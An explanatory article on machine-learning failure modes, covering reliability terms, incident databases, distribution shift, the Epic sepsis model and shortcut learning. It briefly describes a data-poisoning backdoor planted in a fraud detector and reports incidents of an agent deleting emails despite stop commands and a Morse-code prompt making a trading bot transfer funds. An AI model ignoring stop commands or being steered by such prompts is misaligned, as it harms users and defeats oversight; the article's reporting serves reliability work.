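# Failure modes of machine learning systems and how to catalogue them for practitioners

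## What is a failure mode of a machine learning system?

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system fails to do its job, specific enough to have a name. Engineers have long kept lists of failure modes, such as sticking valves and cracking bearings, so that later designers can check for them. Machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, also have failure modes. A medical classifier may lose accuracy when a different hospital uses it, and a chatbot may cite a court case that never happened. Several groups now catalogue these failures for the people who build and run the systems. Most of their vocabulary comes from older branches of engineering, and some of the terms need care when applied to trained models.

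To train a machine learning model, a developer gathers examples, such as a few million past payments that investigators have marked as honest or fraudulent, and picks a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The function turns the details of a payment into a score. A training program uses a formula, called the objective, to measure the gap between the scores and the investigators' marks, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink it. The resulting file of numbers does nothing until somebody connects it to a pipeline of new payment records, software that turns scores into decisions, and staff who review the doubtful cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats the whole deployed system as the thing that works or fails, including the model, data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and links to other systems. That applies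 to a fraud detector, and even more to an agent, in which a model plans steps, calls other software and acts on its surroundings.

### From fault to incident

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) defined the standard terms for computing systems in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, because they wanted one vocabulary for accidents and attacks. An invented example shows how the terms fit together. A bank trains a fraud detector on three years of card payments and bank transfers. Some months later, the bank lets customers send money to a phone number and runs these payments through the same detector.

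The *fault* is the underlying defect. Here, the training data held no phone-number payments, so the weights carry no information about what fraud looks like in such payments. A fault is dormant if it has not yet caused a wrong state, and this one was dormant until the new service opened. Then a thief takes over a customer's account and sends £900 to a phone number, and the detector gives the payment a fraud score of 0.02. That score is an *error*, a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure but need not. (Machine learning practitioners use "error" more loosely, for any wrong prediction.) A reviewer looking at the account could still have blocked the payment, but no reviewer is looking, and the bank releases the money. The release is a *failure*, an event in which a system does not deliver its intended function, or delivers it unacceptably, under stated conditions.

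The *failure mode* is the general pattern that the event belongs to, in which the detector fails to flag fraud of a kind missing from its training data. It includes this payment, the next fifty like it, and similar misses at other banks. Practitioners call the cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

An *effect* is a consequence of the failure mode. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) separates the local effect on the item under study from the effect one level up and the end effect on the whole system. It was written for hardware and excludes software, but the same division can be applied to machine learning systems without much difficulty. In the bank, the local effect is that the payment goes through without a flag, the effect one level up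 is that the reviewers never see it, and the end effect is that a customer loses £900. An *incident* is a particular event in which a deployed system caused harm or nearly did, such as the theft from that customer on that day. One failure mode can produce hundreds of incidents, though many failures produce none because somebody corrects them before they do any harm.

Which of these labels applies depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. An engineer who studies the model alone would call its output of 0.02 a failure, while one who studies the bank's payment system would call the same event a fault in a component. Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which the failure of each part acts as a fault in whatever depends on it. A catalogue entry therefore has to state the level to which it applies.

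Failure modes are also easy to confuse with their causes and effects. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) gives a cracked bearing as an example of a failure mode. Metal fatigue would be a cause of it, and a seized shaft would be an effect. Similarly, "unrepresentative training data" is a cause and "customers lose money" is an effect, and neither phrase describes the misbehaviour an engineer should look for.

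### Failure relative to what?

Whether the missed payment counts as a failure depends on what the bank claimed about its detector. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence.

The failure definition sets out what is unacceptable, and it is meant to cover bad processes as well as bad results. Under this definition, an assistant that reaches the right answer by opening files it had no permission to read has failed. Similarly, if a system writes out its reasoning, a correct answer after an invalid argument counts as a reasoning failure, whereas a system that stops and refers an unsupported case to a human has done its job. This standard is demanding and hard to check because, as its proponents acknowledge, the written reasoning may not reflect how the system arrived at its answer.

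The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions under which the claim holds, including any drift and attacks the developer expects. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Earlier results may no longer apply when somebody changes a prompt, model, tool or policy, so Pan and colleagues want the affected parts tested again.

For the bank, the failure definition might be releasing a fraudulent payment of more than £100, or delaying a legitimate one for more than an hour. The envelope might be retail customers paying by card or bank transfer, and the evidence might be last year's test results. The phone-number service put the detector outside its envelope, and the test results did not cover the new payments, even though nobody had changed the model.

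By that standard, the detector did not fail if phone-number payments lay outside the envelope, which gives the developer an excuse. The Department of Defense guarded against a loose standard by requiring contractors to write down performance limits for every specified output, but a written limit can itself be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues therefore judge failure against a system's function, meaning what it is for, rather than its specification. A service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification contains the fault. This makes failure less certain to judge, and they accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". In the bank's case, the detector probably did what was claimed for it, and the payment system around it failed because it released payments that nothing had properly checked.

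Real data show how much these choices matter. Pan and colleagues applied their scheme to self-driving cars that four companies tested on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They counted every disengagement, an exit from autonomous mode, as a failure and found 479. Waymo had the most, with 224, and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars had driven much further. Waymo's rate was 0.083 per thousand miles and Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high. Miles are the *exposure* here, the amount of use against which one counts failures, and ranking the companies by totals alone puts them in the wrong order. Pan and colleagues also point out that the count misses cases in which a car behaves dangerously and nobody takes over.

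### How these failures differ from software bugs

An ordinary bug makes code do something its developers did not intend, and a programmer can often point to the line responsible. Machine learning systems contain plenty of ordinary code and have ordinary bugs, but they also have other failures that can be harder to locate.

The specification of a machine learning system lies in its data. The developers of a bank's fraud detector, for example, supply examples and an objective instead of writing down what fraud is, and a training program produces the model from them. If the examples are unlike the world in which the system will work, the system can be wrong even when every line of code is correct. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, complained that machine learning lacked the kind of framework for reasoning about failures that bridge builders and nuclear engineers had been forced to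 develop. They cite a model that learned to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays at one hospital. It did well on that hospital's images but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. They also blame poor documentation, which leaves users to apply a model to purposes its developers never intended.

The behaviour of a machine learning system is also statistical. A detector that catches 95 per cent of fraud misses one case in twenty, and its developers know this when they release it. Each miss is a failure, but a single miss does not show that anything has broken. Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Engineers therefore have to look at failure rates, both overall and for particular groups, because a classifier with high overall accuracy can do very badly on people who were scarce in its training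 data.

Ordinary software can also fail in ways that are hard to reproduce. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large programs are elusive and surface only under rare combinations of internal state and input. But a language model that picks its words partly at random can give two different answers to the same question even when no fault is involved.

A system's output can also be wrong when every component runs as designed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and carries out the wrong repair. No part seems to have failed on its own. In the older vocabulary, one could still call the lack of any check on whether a document is in force a fault, but the fault is in how the parts are combined, and an engineer who tested them one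 at a time might never find it.

### Are models defective "at rest"?

In software security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw in a product its own identifier, so that anyone who runs the product can look it up. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, a post on the AI Incident Database blog, argue that most AI failures are poorly suited to this approach. A flaw in code is discrete and exists "at rest", before anyone is harmed. By contrast, they say, a hiring model trained on biased records successfully reproduces the patterns in those records. A language model that fabricates a citation is also doing what it was designed to do, which is to produce plausible text rather than true text. In their view, harm arises only when such a system is put to a use it is not prepared for.

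A planted backdoor is hard to fit into this view. Suppose somebody with access to the bank's training data adds several thousand payments with an odd reference code, all marked honest. The finished detector behaves normally, except that it treats any payment with the code as honest. The defect is in the weights before the bank processes any live payments. Avižienis and colleagues would class it with Trojan horses and trapdoors, as a malicious fault that enters during development and stays dormant until the right input activates it.

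CVE could probably accommodate it, too. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, examined what would happen if flaws in learning algorithms and trained models received CVE identifiers. The programme's rules do not strictly define a vulnerability, and if a product's owner considers something a vulnerability in it, the rules require everyone else to treat it as one.

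The backdoor does not refute Kornilova and colleagues, who confine their claim to incidents unrelated to security, but it does rule out the broader idea that trained models have no defects until someone uses them. Their own examples are also less clear-cut than they suggest. An auditor can run a hiring model on test applications and measure the skew in its scores before any employer buys it, so the skew exists before the model is put to use. Whether it is a fault depends on that use. A historian studying past hiring might want exactly that skew, while an employer choosing staff should not. A plausible fabricated citation may satisfy a model's training objective, but the legal research tool that produced it has still failed, because its function is to help people find real cases.

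Whether code is flawed also depends on context. Spring and colleagues adopt the CERT Coordination Center's definition of a vulnerability, which refers to a security policy that may be only implicit. They also note that it is unclear whether a dangerous pattern in code that can never run counts as a weakness.

The difference seems to be one of degree. A backdoor is a fault for nearly any honest user, and an engineer can learn most of what matters from the model's name and version. Skewed hiring scores are a fault for some uses but harmless in others, so a useful record has to describe the use. Kornilova and colleagues seem right to recommend matching past incidents to new deployments by intended use, because incidents involving one popular model come from many unrelated applications, while two quite different models doing the same work may share a risk.

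### Catalogues, taxonomies and incident databases

A *failure-mode catalogue* is a structured list of failure modes, written so that practitioners can recognise, test for and control them. Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published an early one for machine learning in 2019. A *taxonomy* is the scheme of categories that organises such a list. A catalogue describes types of failure rather than particular cases, a distinction long made in software security. Spring and colleagues explain that a CVE identifier belongs to a specific flaw in a specific product, while the Common Weakness Enumeration sorts flaws into types such as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it.

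An *incident database*, such as the AI Incident Database, records events. Kornilova and colleagues warn that the AI Incident Database leans towards events that journalists or academics noticed, so the lack of a matching incident does not show that a planned use is safe. Pan and colleagues would use incident reports to identify kinds of failure but not to calculate rates, because the reports almost never include the exposure data that rates require.

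Many catalogues borrow from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet method in which engineers list the ways each part or function could fail, along with the causes, effects and controls, and usually score each one. FMEA grew out of American military and aerospace engineering in the mid-twentieth century, but accounts of its origin conflict. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) dates it to 1949, SAE's *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001) places the first formal methods in the early 1960s, and the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) credits NASA.

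## Why does wider deployment make failures matter more?

A system can become more reliable and still cause more harm each year because people use it more. Wider deployment also tends to bring longer tasks, dependence on a few shared models, and settings in which a single mistake does more harm. Simple arithmetic shows how large these effects could be, though its assumptions only partly hold for real systems.

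### More uses

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in every 10,000 conversations. At a million conversations a day, that makes 100 harmful answers a day. The developer then improves the model until it fails only once in 100,000 conversations, but use grows fiftyfold, to 50 million conversations a day. The improved model gives 500 harmful answers a day. The number of failures falls only if the failure rate shrinks by a larger factor than use grows.

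Something similar seems to have happened when people talked to chatbots about suicide. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate that US conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the share in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them fell from about 60 per cent to 33 per cent, but the number of these bad responses still rose, from 2.4 million to 4 million. They found no complete count of such conversations, so they started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined this with figures on user numbers, market share and the behaviour of successive ChatGPT models.

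The annual totals don't show the sharp change in the second half of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of bad responses was about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. Over the two years, weekly American users grew about sevenfold, from 34 million to 243 million. These inputs imply about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, so the lower share of bad responses roughly offset the growth in users.

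These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. OpenAI also measured bad responses in conversations it described as challenging, so the share in ordinary ones may be lower. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for plausible errors in their inputs, they found only a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while harm per use fell.

### Failures too rare for tests to find

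A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses is also hard to find before release. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough tests, all passing, to bring this chance down to 5 per cent or less. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for small *p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

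By this rule, 1,000 clean tests exclude only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent, and at a million uses a day a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million uses a day would produce a failure about every fifteen minutes.

The rule also holds only if the tests resemble actual use. Thirty thousand card-payment tests without a failure would have given the bank in the earlier example no evidence about payments to phone numbers. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on conditions in which failures are likely or severe, for instance by corrupting the inputs or making an agent's tools fail. This finds failure modes with less effort than random testing, but the failure rate under these conditions is not the rate in ordinary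 use.

### Longer tasks

A chatbot that answers one question can fail only once, but an agent that repairs a program or arranges a trip may take a hundred steps and can fail at any of them. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step. By the rule of three, a developer would need to observe about 30,000 steps without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low.

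The 63 per cent figure includes failures that the agent notices and corrects. If it corrected half of its failures, the chance of an uncorrected one would be about 39 per cent. Failures may also cluster in a few tasks, in which case fewer tasks go wrong than the calculation suggests.

### Shared models

Organisations often guard against a model's mistakes by having a second model check its work. Suppose each model gets 5 per cent of cases wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 of the cases, or 1 in 400. If their mistakes are related, the chance is

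P(both fail) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the failure rate of each model and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when the models always fail together. With *p* = 0.05 and *ρ* = 0.5, the result is 0.0025 + 0.02375, or about 1 in 38. That is more than ten times as often as before. The second model is still right 95 per cent of the time overall, but it misses slightly more than half of the first model's mistakes.

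The value of 0.5 is illustrative. The real correlation will vary with the models and the task, but there are good reasons not to assume it is zero. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently.

Organisations that use the same model can share its failures. If a hundred banks buy the same fraud detector, a thief who finds a kind of payment it misses can try that payment at all of them. This correlation makes failures more likely to happen at once, when staff and backup systems are least able to cope, though it does not change the average number of failures across the banks.

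### Higher stakes

As systems spread, people connect them to email accounts, payment systems and vehicles. Pan and colleagues approximate the risk from a system as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They add that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. Suppose that, of 10,000 failures, 9,999 cost £1 each and one costs £1 million. The average cost is about £101, and the £1 million failure accounts for 99 per cent of the total. A tester who saw a few hundred of these failures would probably conclude that they cost £1 each.

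*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a list of new entries in the AI Incident Database, includes several cases in which a system's freedom to act determined the damage. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta AI alignment director despite commands to stop. In May a user of the social network X reportedly sent a prompt in Morse code that led a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. A chatbot with no access to an inbox or a wallet could only have produced strange text. The damage also depends on where a system is used. Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake of February 2023, and millions of people did not receive an urgent warning.

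New settings can make failures more frequent as well as more severe, as the bank found when it opened its phone-number service. They also affect whether anyone can withdraw a faulty system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts self-driving cars with software for making deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or voices). When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in 2018, Uber immediately suspended its autonomous operations. Users had copied the open-source deepfake tools thousands of times before any regulator took an interest, and no company or agency can recall those copies.

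### Do better models cancel this?

Better models fail less often, but accuracy on a single attempt is a poor guide to how often a model will be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 136 easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, with four slightly different versions of each task. They ran each version six times and used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16.

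The five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on a single try (97.8 to 91.2 per cent) and by more than 29 points on the stricter measure (92.4 to 63.0 per cent).

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so these are not everyday failure rates. The results also do not show that people are more reliable. Four people tried the original version of each task, and on the tasks that remained in the benchmark they were right 91 per cent of the time, below the best models' score on a single try. The researchers did not test whether people could answer every version correctly repeatedly.

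In these results, failures were close to independent across different versions of a task, but not across repeated attempts at the same question. If all 16 answers were independent, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get all of them right on only 61 per cent of the tasks. The best models did much better because a model that answers a question correctly once will usually do so again. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 per cent on the stricter measure, close to the 77.4 per cent expected if failures on different versions were independent. This suggests that the calculation for long tasks is more realistic for an agent whose steps keep changing than for one that repeats the same operation, although Kelly and colleagues tested only single questions and answers.

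Different models in the study also tended to fail on the same questions. Fifteen of the 18 models failed one version of a spatial reasoning task. That version produced 78 wrong or missing answers in 108 attempts, while the other three versions produced only 11 combined. The models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a second model from another company may not fail independently of the first. But a benchmark made of questions that models tend to get wrong may exaggerate the overlap.

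The newer versions of two models fell short on the stricter measure about half as often as their predecessors. The rate fell from 17 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 50 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 26 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. But if use doubled, the total number of failures would be about the same as before.

The improvement is also uneven. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason did little to reduce them. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual tasks. An engineer who wanted the model to read gauges could not see this weakness in its overall score. Agents may have a similar problem. Kelly and colleagues cite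 work by Rabanser and colleagues (2026) in which agents' consistency and robustness improved more slowly than their accuracy.

### What do incident counts show?

The number of recorded incidents has grown. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 per cent. The annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. Atherton counted 148 new entries from May to July 2026, up from 108 between November 2025 and January 2026.

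The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, automatically collects news reports in many languages and finds far more. Its monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. By mid-November 2026, its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,050 incidents and hazards, roughly 2,000 more than two months earlier. This total includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, so it is not comparable with the monthly incident counts.

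These numbers are raw counts, not failure rates. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on the amount of use, the harm per use and the likelihood that somebody reports the harm. The 55 per cent rise in 2025 could come from any of them. If use doubled that year and reporting habits stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22 per cent.

The interests of both editors and journalists shape the database. For example, Atherton became interested in AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press, which added a cluster of entries. Atherton warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurred. Many entries also concern events from earlier years.

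Abraham and colleagues compared the database with a more complete record from California, which requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays did not raise it much. The series differ in scope, since their sample from the database included Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. Even so, it would be unwise to read much into the database's monthly changes.

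The counts also mix misuse with malfunction. Atherton put 27 of the 148 new entries under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence operations, compared with 18 under robots and other physical systems and 11 under agents and cybersecurity. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the database's entries by cause and type of harm, labels 51 per cent of reported incidents as intentional. When a fraudster clones a voice, the software may be working as its developer intended. The software has failed if the developer claimed that safeguards would prevent such use, but many news reports do not mention any such claim.

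The OECD's monitor covers an even broader range of events. For November 2026, it lists as hazards Chinese projects' dependence on American chips and a robotics company's failure to pay its staff after its chief executive borrowed company money to buy a house. It lists an outage of Microsoft's services as an incident, even though Microsoft denied that AI had caused it.

Incidents also vary enormously in size. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases matching their question about chatbots and self-harm, and found two in 2024 and twelve in 2025. Each 2024 case concerned one person's suicide, but a few of the 2025 cases described whole groups of users. A language model estimated that the twelve cases involved between 10,000 and 110,000 harms in total. These counts are also much smaller than the estimated millions of conversations with bad responses, because most such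 conversations never reach a newspaper unless someone is physically harmed.

Exposure is the hardest figure to obtain. California requires self-driving car companies to report their mileage. Using this data, Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of incidents in the database stayed almost flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the number per million miles declined. The decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274), so it may have been due to chance. Few other systems have a comparable record. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires certain companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but does not require the authorities to publish the reports.

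The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. This is consistent with models improving, but the share can fall even if the number of such incidents rises. In a hypothetical case where these failures caused 40 of 90 incidents in one year and 80 of 360 in a later year, their share would halve while their number doubled. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents, and the growth of deepfakes alone would reduce the share of every other kind of incident.

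The labels are also uncertain, because a language model assigns them. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two human experts on only ten incidents. The experts agreed only modestly about severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the detailed risk categories, which include lack of capability or robustness, the leading models agreed with the experts nearly as much as the experts agreed with each other, but with only ten incidents, changing one label moves the score by ten percentage points.

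The OECD remarks that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be receiving more attention. Rising incident counts therefore don't prove that AI is becoming more dangerous, since greater press interest in AI could account for much of the rise. But the falling share is weak evidence that AI has become safer, because more news about AI share prices or legislation would lower it even if the number of failures stayed the same.

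Surveys do not depend on newspaper coverage. In one that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8 per cent of organisations reported AI incidents in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those that did, the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent, while the proportion with one or two fell from 42 to 29 per cent. The organisations reporting incidents in 2025 may have had less reliable systems, or they may have used AI more.

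## How do trained models fail, with and without an attacker?

A trained model can fail without an attacker. The world may change after training, or the model may rely on a pattern that holds only in its training data. It may be more confident than its accuracy justifies, or its training may have rewarded the wrong behaviour. An attacker can exploit any of these weaknesses, and can also tamper with the model's training data or input text. Pan and colleagues classify most accidental failures as failures of a technical component, separate from failures in how an agent plans and acts.

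### Distribution shift

A fraud detector estimates an answer *y* (fraudulent or honest) from an input *x* (the details of a payment). Its training data come from a joint distribution with two parts:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*)

P(*x*) describes how common each kind of payment is, and P(*y* | *x*) describes how often payments of that kind are fraudulent. Either can change after training.

P(*x*) changed when the bank in the earlier example let customers send money to phone numbers. Now suppose that payments look the same as before, but a gang starts testing stolen cards at an online game shop. The fraction of £40 payments to that shop that are fraudulent rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. P(*x*) has barely changed, but P(*y* | *x*) has risen fiftyfold for these payments, so a fraud score of 0.001 is now far too low.

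An engineer can detect a change in P(*x*) by comparing new inputs with the training data, without knowing the right answers. Detecting a change in P(*y* | *x*) requires those answers, which for fraud may arrive weeks later, when customers read their statements. If only P(*x*) has changed, the developer can retrain with more weight on the old examples that resemble the new inputs. This doesn't help with the phone-number payments, which have no old examples to reweight. If P(*y* | *x*) has changed, the old answers are misleading and the developer needs new ones.

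Often both parts change together. Suppose 10 per cent of a clinic's patients have a disease. The clinic's test detects 90 per cent of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of people without it (its specificity). Among 10,000 patients, 900 of the 1,000 with the disease test positive, and so do 450 of the 9,000 without it. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is 900 out of 1,350, or 67 per cent.

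The clinic then starts screening the general public, of whom 1 per cent have the disease. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 with the disease test positive, along with 495 of the 9,900 without it. The positive predictive value falls to 90 out of 585, or 15 per cent, though the test is unchanged and works as well as before on both sick and healthy people. Overall accuracy rises slightly, from 94.5 to 95.0 per cent, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

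If the clinic knows the new prevalence, it can correct for it. A positive result used to mean odds of 2 to 1 that the patient had the disease. The odds before testing have since fallen by a factor of 11, from 1 in 9 to 1 in 99. A positive result therefore now means odds of 2 to 11, or a 15 per cent chance of disease. The correction assumes that the disease looks the same in both groups. If people in the general public have milder cases, the test may also miss more of them.

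A model can also cause a shift itself. Saria and Subbaswamy warn of feedback loops, in which a decision tool changes the practice that produces its future training data, and give predictive policing as an example. The bank has a version of this problem because, if it blocks every high-scoring payment, it may never find out which were honest.

To catch unreliable predictions in use, Saria and Subbaswamy suggest checking whether each new case is close to any training examples and whether the model was accurate on those nearby. The first check would probably have flagged the phone-number payments. Neither would have caught the game-shop fraud, because those payments are close to many old examples that the model got right.

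### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's model on records of 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, about 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but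 the Michigan team found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18 per cent of all stays. Only 12 per cent of those alerts were correct.

The model also performed poorly in some tests beyond Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results for several of Epic's prediction tools, including ones for readmission and missed appointments, and found that they performed worse and varied more in outside tests than in Epic's own.

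The evidence does not quite support attributing all of this to distribution shift. A change in prevalence alone, which was the clinic's problem, cannot explain a low AUC, because AUC compares pairs of patients and does not depend on how many have the disease. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests three possible causes. The model may not have carried over well to new hospitals, which would be distribution shift. The other two possible causes are that its developers judged it against a definition of sepsis that was not based on clinical criteria, and that they included antibiotics among its inputs.

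Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it learns from a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, using scores it produced in live use. It outperformed the first version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

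The sites still differed a good deal. For each one, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

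If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. Prevalence alone does not explain the differences between the hospitals. MetroHealth had the lowest prevalence of sepsis but a higher positive predictive value than Michigan, because the model raised far fewer false alarms there. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's positive predictive value would have been about 6 per cent.

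These results also make the model look somewhat better than it was. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

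### Shortcut learning and underspecification

In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its data but has no useful connection with it. For example, a model that predicts sepsis may have antibiotic orders among its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model can make its predictions partly by detecting that suspicion. This improves its score in a test on past patients but is little help to a doctor treating a patient.

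Wong and colleagues checked the second version for a similar problem by discarding every score it produced after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so it does not seem to depend much on staff's suspicions.

The chest X-ray model mentioned earlier, which did badly at other hospitals, may also have relied on a shortcut. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify which hospital system an image came from more than 99 per cent of the time. About 34 per cent of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent from another. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone would have achieved an AUC of about 0.86. Training a network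 on both hospitals' images therefore strongly rewarded it for recognising the hospital, which is useless for detecting pneumonia at a third hospital.

An ordinary test set does not expose a shortcut, because developers usually set it aside from the data they collected for training, and the shortcut works on that data too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes the wider problem. Many different settings of a model's weights can fit the training data equally well, and the random numbers that start the training process help determine which one the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues trained a classifier for diabetic eye disease several times, changing only those random numbers. The resulting models performed almost identically on ordinary test images, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera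 that was missing from the training data.

Picking one of these models by its test score is more or less picking at random for performance on the new camera. Test data from a different source might help, but more data of the same kind would not. A stress test that changes only the suspected shortcut might also help, for instance by cropping out the markers that technicians place on X-rays, but someone has to suspect the shortcut first. Testing several retrained copies is useful too, because the training data did not settle the answer for inputs on which the copies disagree.

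### Miscalibration

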